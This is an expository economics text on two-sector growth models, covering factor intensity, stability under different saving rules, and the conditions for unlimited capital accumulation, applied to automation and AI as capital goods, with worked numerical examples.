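# Factor intensity, specialisation and capital accumulation in two-sector models of automation

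## Two sectors, two factors and the meaning of factor intensity

A two-sector growth model describes mathematically an economy in which one industry makes consumer goods and another makes capital goods. Both industries use workers and capital, so the economy has to divide these between them. Using more of them to make capital goods leaves less to consume now but adds more capital for later. Economists use such models to study how that division affects wages, profits and growth, and lately to study automation, since robots and AI systems are capital goods that can do work people do today.

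Meade and Uzawa published the model almost simultaneously, Meade in *A Neo-Classical Theory of Economic Growth* (1960, though later writers usually date it to 1961) and Uzawa in *On a Two-Sector Model of Economic Growth* (1961). Uzawa, who had trained as a mathematician, said in *An Interview with Hirofumi Uzawa* (Okuno-Fujiwara and Shell, 2008) that the idea came from a summer spent trying to put the second volume of Marx's *Das Kapital* into precise analytical form. HET Website's *The Uzawa Two-Sector Growth Model* describes an explosion of research in the 1960s that "evaporated" in the 1970s.

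Automation renewed interest in the two-sector model because the investment sector may come to produce something that does workers' jobs. A loom or an oven gives a worker more to work with, while a robot that takes over the whole job is closer to an extra worker. The economist Edmund Phelps treats such a robot as an extra worker in *The Robot Question*. These robots lower the ratio of capital to total labour, so wages fall and profits rise. He gets the same result in a two-sector setting where labour makes the capital good and the capital good makes the consumer good. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) uses "artificial labour" for a stock that does human work but that owners build up by investing, as they do with capital. In *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026), one sector makes final goods and another makes AI, which can help to make more AI.

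### Why one good is not enough

The standard growth model has only one sector, so it cannot represent differences in factor intensity between sectors. Robert Solow's 1956 paper, *A Contribution to the Theory of Economic Growth*, describes an economy with "only one commodity". Households consume part of the output and save the rest, which becomes capital without being converted into a different good. Corn, for example, can be eaten or planted as seed, and growing it takes the same land and labour in either case.

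In a one-sector economy, machines and bread are produced with the same technology. Giving up one loaf always yields one machine, so the price of a machine is always one loaf. A one-sector model therefore can't be used to study whether building machines takes more capital per worker than baking bread, or what happens to wages when machines become cheaper relative to bread.

### The model

The two-sector model gives each good its own production function, a rule that turns quantities of capital and labour into output. With C for the output of the consumption sector and I for the output of the investment sector:

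C = F_C(K_C, L_C)

I = F_I(K_I, L_I)

K_C and L_C are the capital and labour at work in the consumption sector, K_I and L_I those in the investment sector. Together they make up the economy's whole supply, so K_C + K_I = K and L_C + L_I = L. The capital stock of the next period is new output plus whatever has survived:

K(t+1) = I(t) + (1 − δ)K(t)

Here δ is the depreciation rate, the fraction of capital that wears out in one period. If an economy starts with 120 machines, builds 40 more and has a δ of 0.1, 12 of the old machines wear out and the next period starts with 148. If δ is 1, all 120 old machines wear out and the next period starts with only the 40 new ones.

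Ray and Mookherjee (2021), in *Growth, Automation, and the Long-Run Share of Labor*, use the same accumulation equation in a model with robots and stress an asymmetry between capital and raw human labour. Capital has a production function, and an owner can keep acquiring more of it indefinitely. Human labour is not manufactured, and nobody can accumulate it in the same way because each person's skills are tied to that person.

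Two assumptions keep the algebra manageable. The first is that the production functions have constant returns to scale, so if one worker and two machines bake one loaf, ten workers and twenty machines bake ten. Solow points out that this leaves out any scarce input, such as land, that nobody can increase. The second, made in Uzawa's *Optimal Growth in a Two-Sector Model of Capital Accumulation* (1963), is that capital and labour can move between sectors at no cost, as if an oven could also serve as a lathe. Meade's term for this is "malleable". It is plainly false of most equipment over a month and less false over a decade. Under this assumption, workers and capital go wherever they earn most, so the whole economy has one wage, w, and one rental price of capital, r.

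The argument relies mainly on two relative prices. The wage-rental ratio, ω, is w divided by r. If hiring a worker costs 30 a day and renting a machine costs 10, ω is 3. The relative price of investment goods, p, is the price of a machine in units of the consumption good. If a machine costs the same as 500 loaves, p is 500. Under competition each good sells for what it costs to make, so p also measures the cost of making a machine relative to that of making a loaf.

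### Factor intensity

The factor intensity of a sector is the ratio of capital to labour that its firms use at given factor prices, written k_C for the consumption sector and k_I for the investment sector. Suppose a loaf takes 1 unit of labour and the use of 2 machines, while building a machine takes 2 units of labour and the use of 1 machine. Then k_C is 2 and k_I is 0.5, so the consumption sector is the capital-intensive one.

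Give this economy 120 workers and 120 machines. Jones (1965), in *The Structure of Simple General Equilibrium Models*, writes full employment as one equation per factor, which here gives

C + 2I = 120 (labour)

2C + I = 120 (capital)

and the only solution is 40 loaves and 40 machines.

A sector's factor intensity does not depend on its size. With 72 machines instead of 120, the same equations give 8 loaves and 56 new machines. The investment sector uses 56 of the 72 machines and the bakeries only 16, but the bakeries are still the capital-intensive sector because they use two machines per worker, compared with half a machine per worker in the investment sector. Cost shares are a more reliable guide to intensity than the total amounts of each factor used. When a worker and a machine cost the same to hire, labour accounts for two thirds of the cost of a new machine and one third of the cost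 of a loaf. Jones notes that the labour-intensive sector always has the larger labour share.

Because the recipes differ, the trade-off between the two goods also varies with how much of each is produced. If the economy with 120 of each factor makes only bread, it runs out of machines at 60 loaves and leaves half its workers idle. Giving up the first 20 loaves yields 40 machines, because making machines employs the idle workers. Giving up the remaining 40 loaves yields only 20 more. In a one-good economy the trade-off would be constant. Okuno-Fujiwara and Shell regard the curved frontier, which reflects the changing trade-off, as the source of the model's richer dynamics.

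Real firms can change their recipes. The elasticity of substitution is the percentage by which firms raise their capital-labour ratio when ω rises by 1 per cent. It is zero when the recipe is fixed and one with the Cobb-Douglas production function, a common textbook form in which each factor's share of cost stays constant. Under Cobb-Douglas, if labour becomes twice as expensive relative to capital, firms use twice as many machines per worker. A Cobb-Douglas version of the bakery example would have k_C = 2ω and k_I = ω/2, which reproduces the ratios of 2 and 0.5 when ω is 1.

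The definition includes the words "at given factor prices" because the ranking can change with those prices. If the bakers still use a fixed two machines per worker while the machine-builders follow k_I = ω/2, the consumption sector is capital-intensive at ω = 1. At ω = 6, the machine-builders use three machines per worker, so the investment sector is capital-intensive instead. Economists call this a factor-intensity reversal. Uzawa analyses economies with a constant ranking before turning to the general case.

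### From prices to wages

Suppose the price of machines rises. The effect on wages follows from the two cost equations, with the price of a loaf set at 1:

w + 2r = 1 (a loaf)

2w + r = p (a machine)

If p is 1, the wage and the rental are both one third of a loaf. If p rises by 10 per cent, to 1.1, the wage rises by 20 per cent, to 0.40, and the rental falls by 10 per cent, to 0.30. The percentage rise in the wage is twice that in the price of machines. Workers are better off whichever good they buy, because their wage buys 20 per cent more bread or about 9 per cent more machinery.

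Wolfgang Stolper and Paul Samuelson established the general result in 1941. A rise in the relative price of a good raises the real return to the factor that its makers use intensively and lowers the real return to the other factor. This happens because the percentage change in each good's price is a weighted average of the percentage changes in the two factor prices. If the price of machines rises and the price of bread does not, one factor price must rise by a larger percentage than the price of machines, and the other must fall. Jones calls this the magnification effect.

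Rigid recipes do not drive the result. Jones shows that for small price changes the link between goods prices and factor prices is the same when firms can substitute, since the saving from switching recipes is negligible next to the change in cost itself. Uzawa gives the version with substitution as a formula for how p responds to ω:

(1/p)(dp/dω) = 1/(k_I + ω) − 1/(k_C + ω)

The right-hand side is positive when the consumption sector is capital-intensive. At the starting point of the example it equals 1/1.5 − 1/3, or one third, so a 1 per cent rise in the price of machines goes with a rise of about 3 per cent in the wage-rental ratio. If the two sectors had the same intensity at every ω, the expression would be zero, p would be constant, and the model would reduce to the one-good case.

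With the recipes exchanged, a loaf takes 2 units of labour and 1 machine, and a machine takes 1 unit of labour and 2 machines. The same 10 per cent rise in p then lowers the wage from 0.33 to 0.30 and raises the rental to 0.40. So whether cheaper machines help or hurt workers in this model depends on which sector is capital-intensive.

### From capital to output

If firms start from the original recipes and the stock of machines rises by 10 per cent, from 120 to 132, while the prices of bread and machines stay fixed, factor prices do not change either. Firms therefore have no reason to alter their recipes. The full-employment equations now give 48 loaves and 36 new machines, so bread output has risen by 20 per cent and machine output has fallen by 10 per cent.

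More capital makes one industry shrink because the extra machines need workers, and every worker already has a job. Baking 8 more loaves takes 8 workers and 16 machines. Building 4 fewer machines frees 8 workers and 4 machines, and those 4 plus the 12 new ones make up the 16. Tadeusz Rybczynski proved the general result in 1955 that, at given prices, an increase in one factor makes the sector that uses it intensively grow more than proportionally and the other sector shrink.

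| | Start | 10% more capital, same prices | Machines 10% dearer, same capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loaves (C) | 40 | 48 | 40 |
| New machines (I) | 40 | 36 | 40 |
| Wage (w), in loaves | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| Rental (r), in loaves | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.30 |

The percentages for quantities match those for prices, and Jones built his exposition around that symmetry. Output in the last column is unchanged only because each sector uses fixed amounts of labour and capital per unit of output. If firms could substitute between the two, a higher price for machines would also draw workers and capital into building them.

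If the recipes are swapped, the 12 extra machines shift the mix the other way, to 36 loaves and 48 new machines, so more capital leads to more output of capital.

The condition "at given prices" is restrictive. A small country that trades at world prices comes close to meeting it. In a closed economy, a glut of bread makes bread cheaper relative to machines, which pulls resources back towards machine-building. Jones shows that if the elasticity of substitution between the two goods in demand is no greater than the economy's overall elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, this price change more than offsets the magnification, so the mix of output shifts by less than the mix of factors.

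### The range of diversification

The Rybczynski effect ends when the shrinking sector reaches zero. In the original example, with 120 workers, machine-building disappears once the capital stock reaches 240, and baking disappears if the stock falls to 60. These limits are 2 and 0.5 units of capital per worker, which are the capital intensities of the two sectors. The range of diversification is the set of capital-labour ratios between these limits, where both sectors operate and both factors are fully employed. Outside this range the economy is in complete specialisation, with only one sector producing.

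Deardorff's (2002) *Introduction to the Lerner Diagram*, a teaching note on the standard diagram of this model, shows that the effect of extra capital depends on whether the economy is inside what trade theorists call the "diversification cone". Inside the cone, where both sectors operate, extra capital changes what the economy makes but does not change factor prices, as long as goods prices stay fixed. Outside it, there is no second sector to release workers. The same workers in the same industry must use the extra capital, so output rises less than in proportion to capital and factor prices change.

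In the Cobb-Douglas version of the example, the economy with 240 machines bakes 120 loaves and builds nothing. Doubling the stock to 480 machines at the same goods prices raises output to about 190 loaves, an increase of some 59 per cent, and doubles the wage-rental ratio. With rigid recipes, the extra 240 machines would stand idle and their rental would fall to zero.

When firms can substitute between factors, the edges of the range depend on p, because a change in p changes ω and therefore both intensities. An economy can therefore leave the range through a change in its capital-labour ratio or in prices.

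### Two questions that are easy to confuse

The analysis so far covers a single moment, with the capital stock given. Over time the investment sector adds to that stock, which raises two separate questions.

Factor intensity affects whether a mixed output is stable. As capital accumulates, the capital-labour ratio changes, and so does the mix of output. The economy may settle at a ratio where both sectors keep producing, or each change may lead to a larger one until one sector shuts down. Uzawa found that his economy always settles if the consumption sector is the capital-intensive one. Solow, quoted by HET Website, found it paradoxical that this result should depend on "such a casual property of the technology".

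The other question is whether capital can grow without limit while human labour and technology stay constant, which is called sustained accumulation. A difference in factor intensity does much less to answer this question. With the original recipes, each new machine takes 2 units of labour, so 120 workers can build at most 60 machines in a period, however much capital they have. At a δ of 0.1, a stock of 600 machines loses 60 a period, so any larger stock would shrink. Exchanging the recipes makes machine-building the capital-intensive sector and raises the maximum sustainable stock to 1,200 machines, but capital still cannot grow without limit.

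In *A Two-Sector Model of Optimal Growth* (Guerrazzi, 2025), capital alone produces all consumption goods, and workers produce only investment goods. Automation therefore makes the consumption sector as capital-intensive as possible, but the capital stock still settles at a finite level as long as labour keeps a fixed share in producing investment goods.

Unlimited growth of capital, however, does not require two sectors. Solow's economy has only one good, and therefore no difference in factor intensity, but he pointed out that its capital per worker rises "beyond all limits" if technology is productive enough and saving is high enough. Capital must be able to keep producing more capital as the labour used with each unit of it falls towards zero. Ray and Mookherjee formulate this requirement for robots as a self-replication condition. Trammell and Korinek (2023) conclude in *Economic Growth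 under Transformative AI* that full automation of production would meet the requirement and raise the growth rate dramatically, while wages could rise or fall.

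## When labour is fixed: how factor intensity governs stability and specialisation

Uzawa's 1961 proof that a capital-intensive consumption sector guarantees stability rests on the assumption that workers spend their whole wage on consumption goods and owners of capital spend their whole income on investment goods. Economists call this rule classical saving, after the classical economists. In the paper, reprinted in a 1989 volume of his work as *On a two-sector model of economic growth, I*, Uzawa also assumed that the workforce grows at a constant rate. Holding the workforce constant simplifies the formulas without changing the argument, since workforce growth reduces capital per worker much as depreciation does.

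### How fast capital grows

Owners of capital receive rK in rentals. A machine costs p, so they buy rK/p machines, and their purchases are the whole output of the investment sector:

I = rK/p

Under competition, r/p equals the marginal product of capital in machine-building, which is the number of extra machines per period that the investment sector gets from using one more machine. If f_I(k_I) is the output of one machine-builder with k_I machines to work with, the marginal product is the slope of that function, f_I'(k_I). Dividing by K and subtracting depreciation gives

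growth rate of capital = f_I'(k_I) − δ

Capital therefore grows fast when machine-builders have few machines each, because an extra machine then adds a lot to their output. As k_I rises, each extra machine adds less. Growth stops when f_I'(k_I) falls to δ, and new machines then only replace those that wear out.

The bakery economy with 120 workers and 120 machines already follows this saving rule. Each worker earns a third of a loaf, so total wages exactly cover the 40 loaves, and rentals exactly cover the 40 new machines. With δ = 0.1, capital grows by a third minus a tenth, or about 23 per cent, in the first period.

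Whether growth slows depends on how k_I changes as machines accumulate. Since k_I rises with the wage-rental ratio ω, we need to relate ω to the economy's capital per worker, k = K/L.

### From capital per worker to the wage-rental ratio

The link comes from the two flows of spending. Wages pay for all the bread, and the consumption sector pays out its revenue to its own workers and to the owners of the machines it uses:

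wL = wL_C + rK_C

Dividing by r and writing K_C as k_C L_C turns this into the share of workers who bake:

L_C/L = ω/(ω + k_C)

In the same way, rentals pay for all the machines, so rK = wL_I + rK_I, and the share of workers who build machines is

L_I/L = k/(ω + k_I)

Everyone works in one sector or the other, so the two shares add up to 1. Solving for k gives

k = k_C(ω + k_I)/(ω + k_C)

At the starting point of the bakery example, k_C is 2, k_I is 0.5 and ω is 1, so the formula correctly gives 2 × 1.5/3 = 1 machine per worker.

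HET Website's *Two-Sector Growth* differentiates this formula to see whether a higher ω goes with a higher k. The result is easiest to read in percentages. Let a_C and a_I be labour's share of costs in the consumption and investment sectors, and σ_C and σ_I the two elasticities of substitution. If ω is 1 per cent higher, k is higher by this percentage:

a_C σ_C + (1 − a_I) σ_I + (a_I − a_C)

The terms with σ_C and σ_I measure substitution and are never negative. The difference a_I − a_C comes from spending. A higher ω moves income from owners, who buy machines, to workers, who buy bread. Production shifts towards bread, and if bakers use more machines per worker than machine-builders do, this raises the demand for machines relative to labour.

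When the consumption sector is capital-intensive, a_I is larger than a_C and the whole expression is positive. For each k, exactly one ω then clears the markets, and ω rises with k. As ω rises, each machine-builder uses more machines, so the marginal product of capital in their sector falls and growth slows. Capital grows below the steady state and shrinks above it, so the economy reaches the same steady state from any starting point.

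In the Cobb-Douglas version of the bakery example, where k_C = 2ω and k_I = ω/2, the formula reduces to k = ω. Capital grows by 23 per cent a period at one machine per worker, by 11 per cent at two and by 3 per cent at four. It stops growing at about 6.1 machines per worker, or 730 machines for the 120 workers.

### When machine-building is the capital-intensive sector

If the bakers and the machine-builders swap technologies, a_I − a_C becomes negative. A higher wage still shifts spending towards bread, but bread is now the labour-intensive good, so the shift raises the demand for labour. Substitution lowers it, and the outcome depends on which effect is stronger.

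Under Cobb-Douglas, substitution always dominates. Both elasticities are 1, so the expression equals exactly 1 whatever the factor-intensity ranking, and k is again equal to ω. Capital in the exchanged version of the bakery economy also stabilises, but much later, at about 37 machines per worker. Growth slows more gradually there because building machines relies more on capital. A capital-intensive investment sector is therefore not enough to make an economy unstable.

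Rigid recipes remove the substitution terms. Suppose a loaf always takes 2 workers and 1 machine, a machine always takes 1 worker and 2 machines, and the economy again has 120 of each. Uzawa's saving rule then allows three outcomes. If ω is 1, the economy makes 40 loaves and 40 machines. If the wage is zero, workers buy nothing and owners order 60 machines, which uses every existing machine but leaves 60 workers idle, keeping the wage at zero. If the rental is zero, workers buy 60 loaves, which employs every worker in baking but leaves 60 machines idle, keeping the rental at zero. The next period starts with 148, 168 or 108 machines respectively, and the technology and capital stock do not determine which outcome occurs. With the original recipes, the two extreme outcomes are impossible because the economy has too few workers to use all its machines in machine-building and too few machines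 to employ all its workers in baking.

This indeterminacy can produce cycles. HET Website's *Two-Sector Growth* describes one such case, which it traces to an example by Ken-ichi Inada (1963). Over a middle range of capital, both a high and a low ω clear the markets. At the high ω, machine-builders already have many machines each, so the marginal product of machines is low and capital shrinks. Once the stock is too small for the high ω to clear the markets, ω drops suddenly and capital starts to grow. When the stock becomes too large for the low ω, ω jumps back up. Uzawa pointed out that such a cycle needs sudden jumps in wages and rentals. If they moved slowly, workers or machines would stand idle for long periods.

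Even so, under classical saving, only one capital-labour ratio keeps capital constant while both sectors operate. The condition f_I'(k_I) = δ fixes k_I, which fixes ω, which fixes k. In *The Existence of Golden Ages and Stability in the Two-Sector Model* (1967), Burmeister proved that this ratio is unique but that capital need not move towards it. If workers also save, there can be several steady states.

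### Solow's objection and other saving rules

Solow objected to the ranking condition almost at once in *Note on Uzawa's Two-Sector Model of Economic Growth*, published in 1961 and reprinted in a 1971 collection. He liked Uzawa's paper and set out to explain it in plain English. But stability was the only point on which Uzawa's results seemed to him to differ in kind from those of his own one-sector model, and he suspected that the saving rule was the source of the difference.

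In 1963 Uzawa replaced it. Everyone now saved the same fraction s of income, whether it came from wages or from rentals. The link between k and ω becomes

k + ω = (k_C + ω)(k_I + ω) / [s(k_C + ω) + (1 − s)(k_I + ω)]

and k now rises with ω under either ranking. The reason is that workers and owners divide their spending in the same way, so moving income from one group to the other no longer moves spending between the two goods. Each capital stock has one market-clearing ω, and the triple outcome of the rigid bakery economy cannot arise.

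Several steady states can still arise because the price of machines changes as capital accumulates. When machine-building is capital-intensive, p falls as ω rises, so accumulation makes machines cheaper relative to bread and the same saving buys more of them. Diminishing returns work against this, and either effect can dominate over some range of capital.

The steady states can be far apart. Suppose households save a fifth of their income, each baker always uses one machine, and a machine-builder with k_I machines makes 0.375 × k_I^0.8 new ones a period. With a δ of 0.1, capital stays constant at about 0.41, 1.65 or 31 machines per worker. It falls to 0.41 if it starts just below 1.65, and rises to 31 if it starts just above. At 1.65, a machine-builder uses about eleven machines to the baker's one, so cheaper machines outweigh diminishing returns. Burmeister calls this kind of system "globally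 stable" because capital always approaches some steady state, though which one depends on where it starts.

Emanuel Drandakis, also in 1963, allowed the two saving rates to differ. He found that the steady state is unique and stable if owners save at least as large a fraction of their income as workers do and the consumption sector is at least as capital-intensive as the investment sector. He also found a condition that does not mention the ranking, namely that σ_C is at least 1. Under classical saving the percentage formula shows why this is enough. It can also be written as

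a_C(σ_C − 1) + (1 − a_I) σ_I + a_I

and only the part with σ_C − 1 can be negative. Burmeister lists a weaker requirement for that saving rule: it is enough that σ_C and σ_I add up to at least 1. When everyone saves the same fraction, σ_C alone has to reach 1. The rigid bakers in the numerical case have a σ_C of zero, which is how that economy escapes the condition.

Later work found the limits of these results. Chacholiades (1974), in *Short-Run Equilibrium and Stability in the Two-Sector Growth Model*, recast the model as an exchange of two goods between two people. He showed that prices settle in the short run if and only if the Marshall-Lerner condition holds. Trade economists use this condition for two countries, and it requires their elasticities of demand for each other's goods to add up to more than 1. Drandakis's condition follows from it. According to HET Website, Michio Morishima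 let people choose how much to work in response to the wage and found that Uzawa's ranking no longer guaranteed stability. Takayama (1965), in *On a Two-Sector Model of Economic Growth with Technological Progress*, added technical change. Steady growth then requires progress of a kind that lets both sectors expand at the same rate.

The elasticity conditions answer Solow only in part. They show that the ranking is not decisive, but they replace it with how easily bakers can substitute machines for workers, which is just as incidental a fact about technology. That ease of substitution also still matters when time is counted in periods. With a constant saving rate, Schmitz and Wenzelburger (2026), in *Complex dynamics in a two-sector Solow–Swan Model*, find that capital can then cycle or move irregularly if σ_C is low enough. Frank Hahn was harsher about the whole enterprise, and in a 1965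 review quoted by HET Website he called the assumptions that ensure a single market-clearing ω "all terrible assumptions".

Another response was to drop fixed saving rules. Uzawa and T. N. Srinivasan did so in the 1960s by asking how much a society ought to save, as HET Website's *Optimal Two-Sector Growth* recounts. Senouci (2011), in *Optimal growth and the golden rule in a two-sector model*, attributes the old instability entirely to fixed saving rates. In his model, a planner weighs present against future consumption, and a poor economy follows a single path to a single steady state whichever sector is more capital-intensive. The wage-rental ratio rises along the way in both cases. Only the price of machines differs, rising if the consumption sector is more capital-intensive and falling if the investment sector is. The steady state satisfies f_I'(k_I) = δ + θ, where θ is the planner's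 discount rate. This is Uzawa's 1961 condition with θ added to account for impatience, and it does not include the consumption sector's technology.

### An economy that runs away

The effect of the ranking is clearest when each sector uses machines and workers in fixed proportions, because neither can be substituted for the other. Y. Shinkai studied that case in 1960, a year before Uzawa's paper, and found that growth is stable if and only if the consumption sector is the capital-intensive one. Two technologies illustrate his result. The figures are the machines and workers needed for one unit of output per year.

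| | Machines per loaf | Workers per loaf | Machines per new machine | Workers per new machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Technology 2 | 4 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Under technology 1, bakers use one machine each and machine-builders use four, so the investment sector is capital-intensive. Under technology 2 the numbers are reversed. A tenth of all machines wear out each year, and the economy has 100 workers.

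Suppose that all workers and machines are in use whenever possible. Full employment then fixes the output of both goods, and households save exactly enough to buy whatever machines the investment sector produces. This assumes that people will accept any division of their income between bread and machines, even one that leaves them no bread.

For technology 1 the full-employment equations are

C + 0.2I = L (labour)

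C + 0.8I = K (capital)

Subtracting one equation from the other gives I = (K − L)/0.6. Every 3 extra machines therefore raise the yearly output of machines by 5. A baker who moves to machine-building brings one machine and needs four, so moving one baker takes 3 extra machines, and that worker then builds 5 machines a year.

Capital stays constant when this output equals the wear, (K − 100)/0.6 = 0.1K, which gives about 106 machines, or 1.06 per worker. This balance is unstable. If the stock is one machine above it, the next year's stock is about 2.57 machines above it, because 0.9 of the extra machine survives and its use adds 1.67 new ones.

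| Year | Tech. 1: machines | Loaves | New machines | Tech. 2: machines | Loaves | New machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 110 | 97 | 17 | 350 | 83 | 83 |
| 1 | 116 | 95 | 26 | 398 | 99 | 3 |
| 2 | 130 | 90 | 50 | 361 | 87 | 65 |
| 3 | 168 | 77 | 113 | 390 | 97 | 17 |
| 4 | 263 | 46 | 272 | 368 | 89 | 53 |
| 5 | 509 | 0 | 500 | 385 | 95 | 26 |

Starting from 110 machines, an economy using technology 1 takes five years to specialise completely in building machines. Bread production stops when the stock reaches four machines per worker, the ratio used in machine-building. In year 5 the stock is 509 machines, so all 100 workers build machines using 400 of the existing ones, and the other 109 stand idle.

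Starting from 105 machines, the same economy ends up making only bread. It builds 8 machines in the first year, loses 10 or 11, and has 103 left. A year later it has 97, fewer than one per worker. That is too few to employ everyone, and the economy can employ the most people by only baking, so it stops building machines. The stock then shrinks by a tenth a year. Having five machines more or fewer at the start determines whether this economy specialises in machines or bread.

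These results depend heavily on passive saving. If a worker and a machine cost the same to hire, households save about 8 per cent of their income in year 0, 75 per cent in year 4 and all of it in year 5. Classical saving could produce the same outputs up to year 4, but only if wages collapsed relative to rentals. Uzawa's formula for the wage-rental ratio with this technology is ω = (4 − k)/(k − 1), so the ratio would have to fall from 29 in year 0 to 0.84 in year 4.

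If households always saved a tenth of their income, technology 1 would not run away. Machines would be fully employed only until their stock reached 130. There would then be so many that their rental fell to zero, and output would stay at 90 loaves and 50 new machines a year. The economy with 105 machines would not die out either, because a tenth of its income would buy more machines than it lost. Factor intensity pushes the economy towards specialisation, but the economy specialises only if saving adjusts in response.

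### An economy that returns

For technology 2 the same steps give I = (4L − K)/0.6. More capital now reduces investment, because the bakers are the ones who need four machines each. Three extra machines move one worker from machine-building to baking, which lowers yearly machine output by 5.

Capital stays constant at about 377 machines, or 3.77 per worker. If the stock is one machine above this level, the next year's stock is about 0.77 below it, and the following year's is about 0.59 above. The table shows these swings shrinking from a start of 350. The economy returns to this level even from a stock far outside the range of diversification. With 100 machines, it builds only machines and has 590 a year later. That is more than its bakers can use, so it builds none until wear brings the stock below 400, and the small swings around 377 then begin.

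The swings appear because production is counted in whole years. A low stock at the start of a year leads to a full year of heavy building, which overshoots the balance. In Uzawa's continuous time, investment would fall as soon as capital rose, and the stock would approach 377 smoothly. Technology 1 would still be unstable in continuous time. Surviving old machines damp the swings, which would widen if capital lasted only one period.

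### The ceiling that labour sets

The two technologies move in opposite ways, yet fixed labour caps both, as it does the bakery economy. A new machine takes 0.2 of a worker under either technology, so the cap is the same:

largest sustainable stock = L/(0.2 × δ) = 50L

If people go on saving everything after year 5, Technology 1 approaches this limit of 5,000 machines for its 100 workers. Most of the machines would sit idle, since 100 workers can operate at most 400 at once. A capital-intensive investment sector makes accumulation self-reinforcing as long as there are bakers left to move into machine-building. The explosive growth of the first five years comes from moving a fixed number of workers between sectors, so it ends once the last baker has moved and further machines add nothing to output.

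Substitution between machines and labour raises the limit on machines per worker but does not remove it, provided that extra machines per worker eventually add almost nothing to output. Burmeister finds the maximum by assuming that society invests everything, so the whole workforce builds machines and f_I(k) = δk in the steady state. In the Cobb-Douglas version of the bakery economy, the maximum is about 16 machines per worker with the original recipes and 250 with the recipes exchanged.

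The consumption sector does not affect this calculation. When inputs are used in fixed proportions, the limit depends only on the number of workers, how fast machines wear out and the labour needed to build each new one. Halving that labour doubles the limit, and the limit disappears only if machines take no labour to build.

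## When capital can reproduce itself: the condition for growth without limit

When firms can substitute machines for labour, a fixed workforce may no longer limit the stock of machines, even if workers help to build every machine. This depends on how much an extra machine adds to machine-builders' output when they already have a great many machines.

If that marginal product, f_I'(k_I), stays above δ by some margin however large k_I becomes, capital can grow for ever. Whether people let it grow depends also on their impatience, which was θ in Senouci's planning model and which the growth literature usually writes ρ. Someone with a ρ of 2 per cent gives up a loaf today only for at least 1.02 loaves next year. Sustained accumulation therefore requires that

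limit of f_I'(k_I) as k_I grows without bound > δ + ρ

Capital then never reaches the steady state of Senouci's model, because no k_I is large enough.

Jones and Manuelli (1990), in *A Convex Model of Equilibrium Growth*, proved a version of this condition for an economy with one good. In their simplest case, output per worker is bk + g(k). The term g(k) has diminishing returns, while bk adds a constant b for each extra machine. Capital and consumption grow without limit if b exceeds δ + ρ. Growth slows towards a positive rate, and capital's share of income approaches 100 per cent.

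Jones and Manuelli also let each unit of the investment good require *a* units of the consumption good. The condition for growth without limit then becomes *b*/*a* > δ + ρ. If *b* is 0.25, δ is 0.10 and ρ is 0.02, growth eventually stops if *a* exceeds about 2.1. An equal inefficiency in making consumption goods leaves people poorer but does not change the long-run growth rate.

### Three ways to build machines

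Suppose that a machine-builder with one machine builds one new machine a year, and that labour and capital each account for half the cost at that point. The elasticity of substitution in the investment sector, σ_I, then determines how output per machine-builder grows as machines accumulate. This output is 2k_I/(1 + k_I) if σ_I is 0.5, √k_I if it is 1 (the Cobb-Douglas case), and (1 + √k_I)²/4 if it is 2. The table gives the marginal product of a machine in each case and in a sector where machines build machines without labour.

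| Machines per machine-builder | σ_I = 0.5 | σ_I = 1 | σ_I = 2 | I = 0.25K_I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| 25 | 0.003 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 0.0002 | 0.05 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| Limit | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

With δ + ρ at 0.12, the Cobb-Douglas sector stops adding to the stock at about 17 machines per machine-builder. More saving raises this limit but cannot remove it. Even if society invested everything, the stock would stop growing at 100 machines per machine-builder. Rebelo (1990) gives the general reason in *Long Run Policy Analysis and Long Run Growth*. If production has constant returns and requires labour or land, adding capital alone brings diminishing returns, and capital's growth rate falls to zero even when people consume nothing.

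At an elasticity of 0.5 the limit is tighter, because output per machine-builder can never exceed two machines a year. People stop adding to the stock at about 3 machines per machine-builder, though the economy could sustain up to 19.

At an elasticity of 2, the marginal product never falls below 0.25, so growth continues. But easy substitution does not guarantee continued growth. If the same machine-builders were 60 per cent less productive, the lower limit would be 0.10, and accumulation would end when the marginal product fell to 0.12, at 25 machines per machine-builder.

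None of these calculations depends on the consumption sector's technology, so the factor-intensity ranking cannot determine whether accumulation can continue without limit. Suppose both sectors are Cobb-Douglas, with capital shares of 90 per cent in investment and 10 per cent in consumption. The investment sector then uses 81 times as much capital per worker at every wage-rental ratio, yet its marginal product of capital still falls towards zero. If one worker with one machine again builds one machine a year, accumulation ends at about 563 million machines per machine-builder. Such a remote limit would hardly matter in practice, but its existence means that a capital-intensive investment sector is not sufficient for sustained accumulation.

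Growth without limit also does not require machine-building to be the more capital-intensive sector. Suppose machine-builders have the elasticity of 2 from the table, so that k_I = ω², and bakers have the same elasticity but rely more on capital, so that k_C = 4ω². The consumption sector is then more capital-intensive at every ω, but capital still grows without limit because its return in machine-building stays above 0.25.

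### A linear investment sector with an ordinary consumption sector

Trammell and Korinek discuss an economy in which machines need no human help to make machines but bakers still need both. Its two production functions are

I = A K_I

C = K_C^α L^(1−α)

where A is the number of machines that one machine builds in a year and α is capital's share of costs in the consumption sector. All the workers bake. Trammell and Korinek assume that a fixed fraction of capital goes into making more capital. Rebelo had already solved the model for people who choose how much to save, and his solution gives the growth rate in terms of technology and preferences.

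A machine must earn the same rental in both sectors. In machine-building it produces A machines, worth pA loaves, and in baking it adds αK_C^(α−1)L^(1−α) loaves. Along a steady path both sectors keep constant fractions of the capital stock, so K_C grows at the same rate g as total capital. The marginal product of capital in baking then falls at the rate (1 − α)g, and since A is constant, p must fall at that rate too.

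Now take the savers. Measured in machines, the return is A − δ. Measured in loaves it is lower, because the machines lose value relative to bread:

return in loaves = A − δ − (1 − α)g

People let their consumption grow faster the further this return exceeds ρ. How much faster depends on η, which measures their reluctance to shift consumption over time:

growth of consumption = (return in loaves − ρ)/η

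The workforce is constant, so consumption grows at αg. Setting αg equal to the right-hand side and solving for g gives

g = (A − δ − ρ)/(1 − α + αη)

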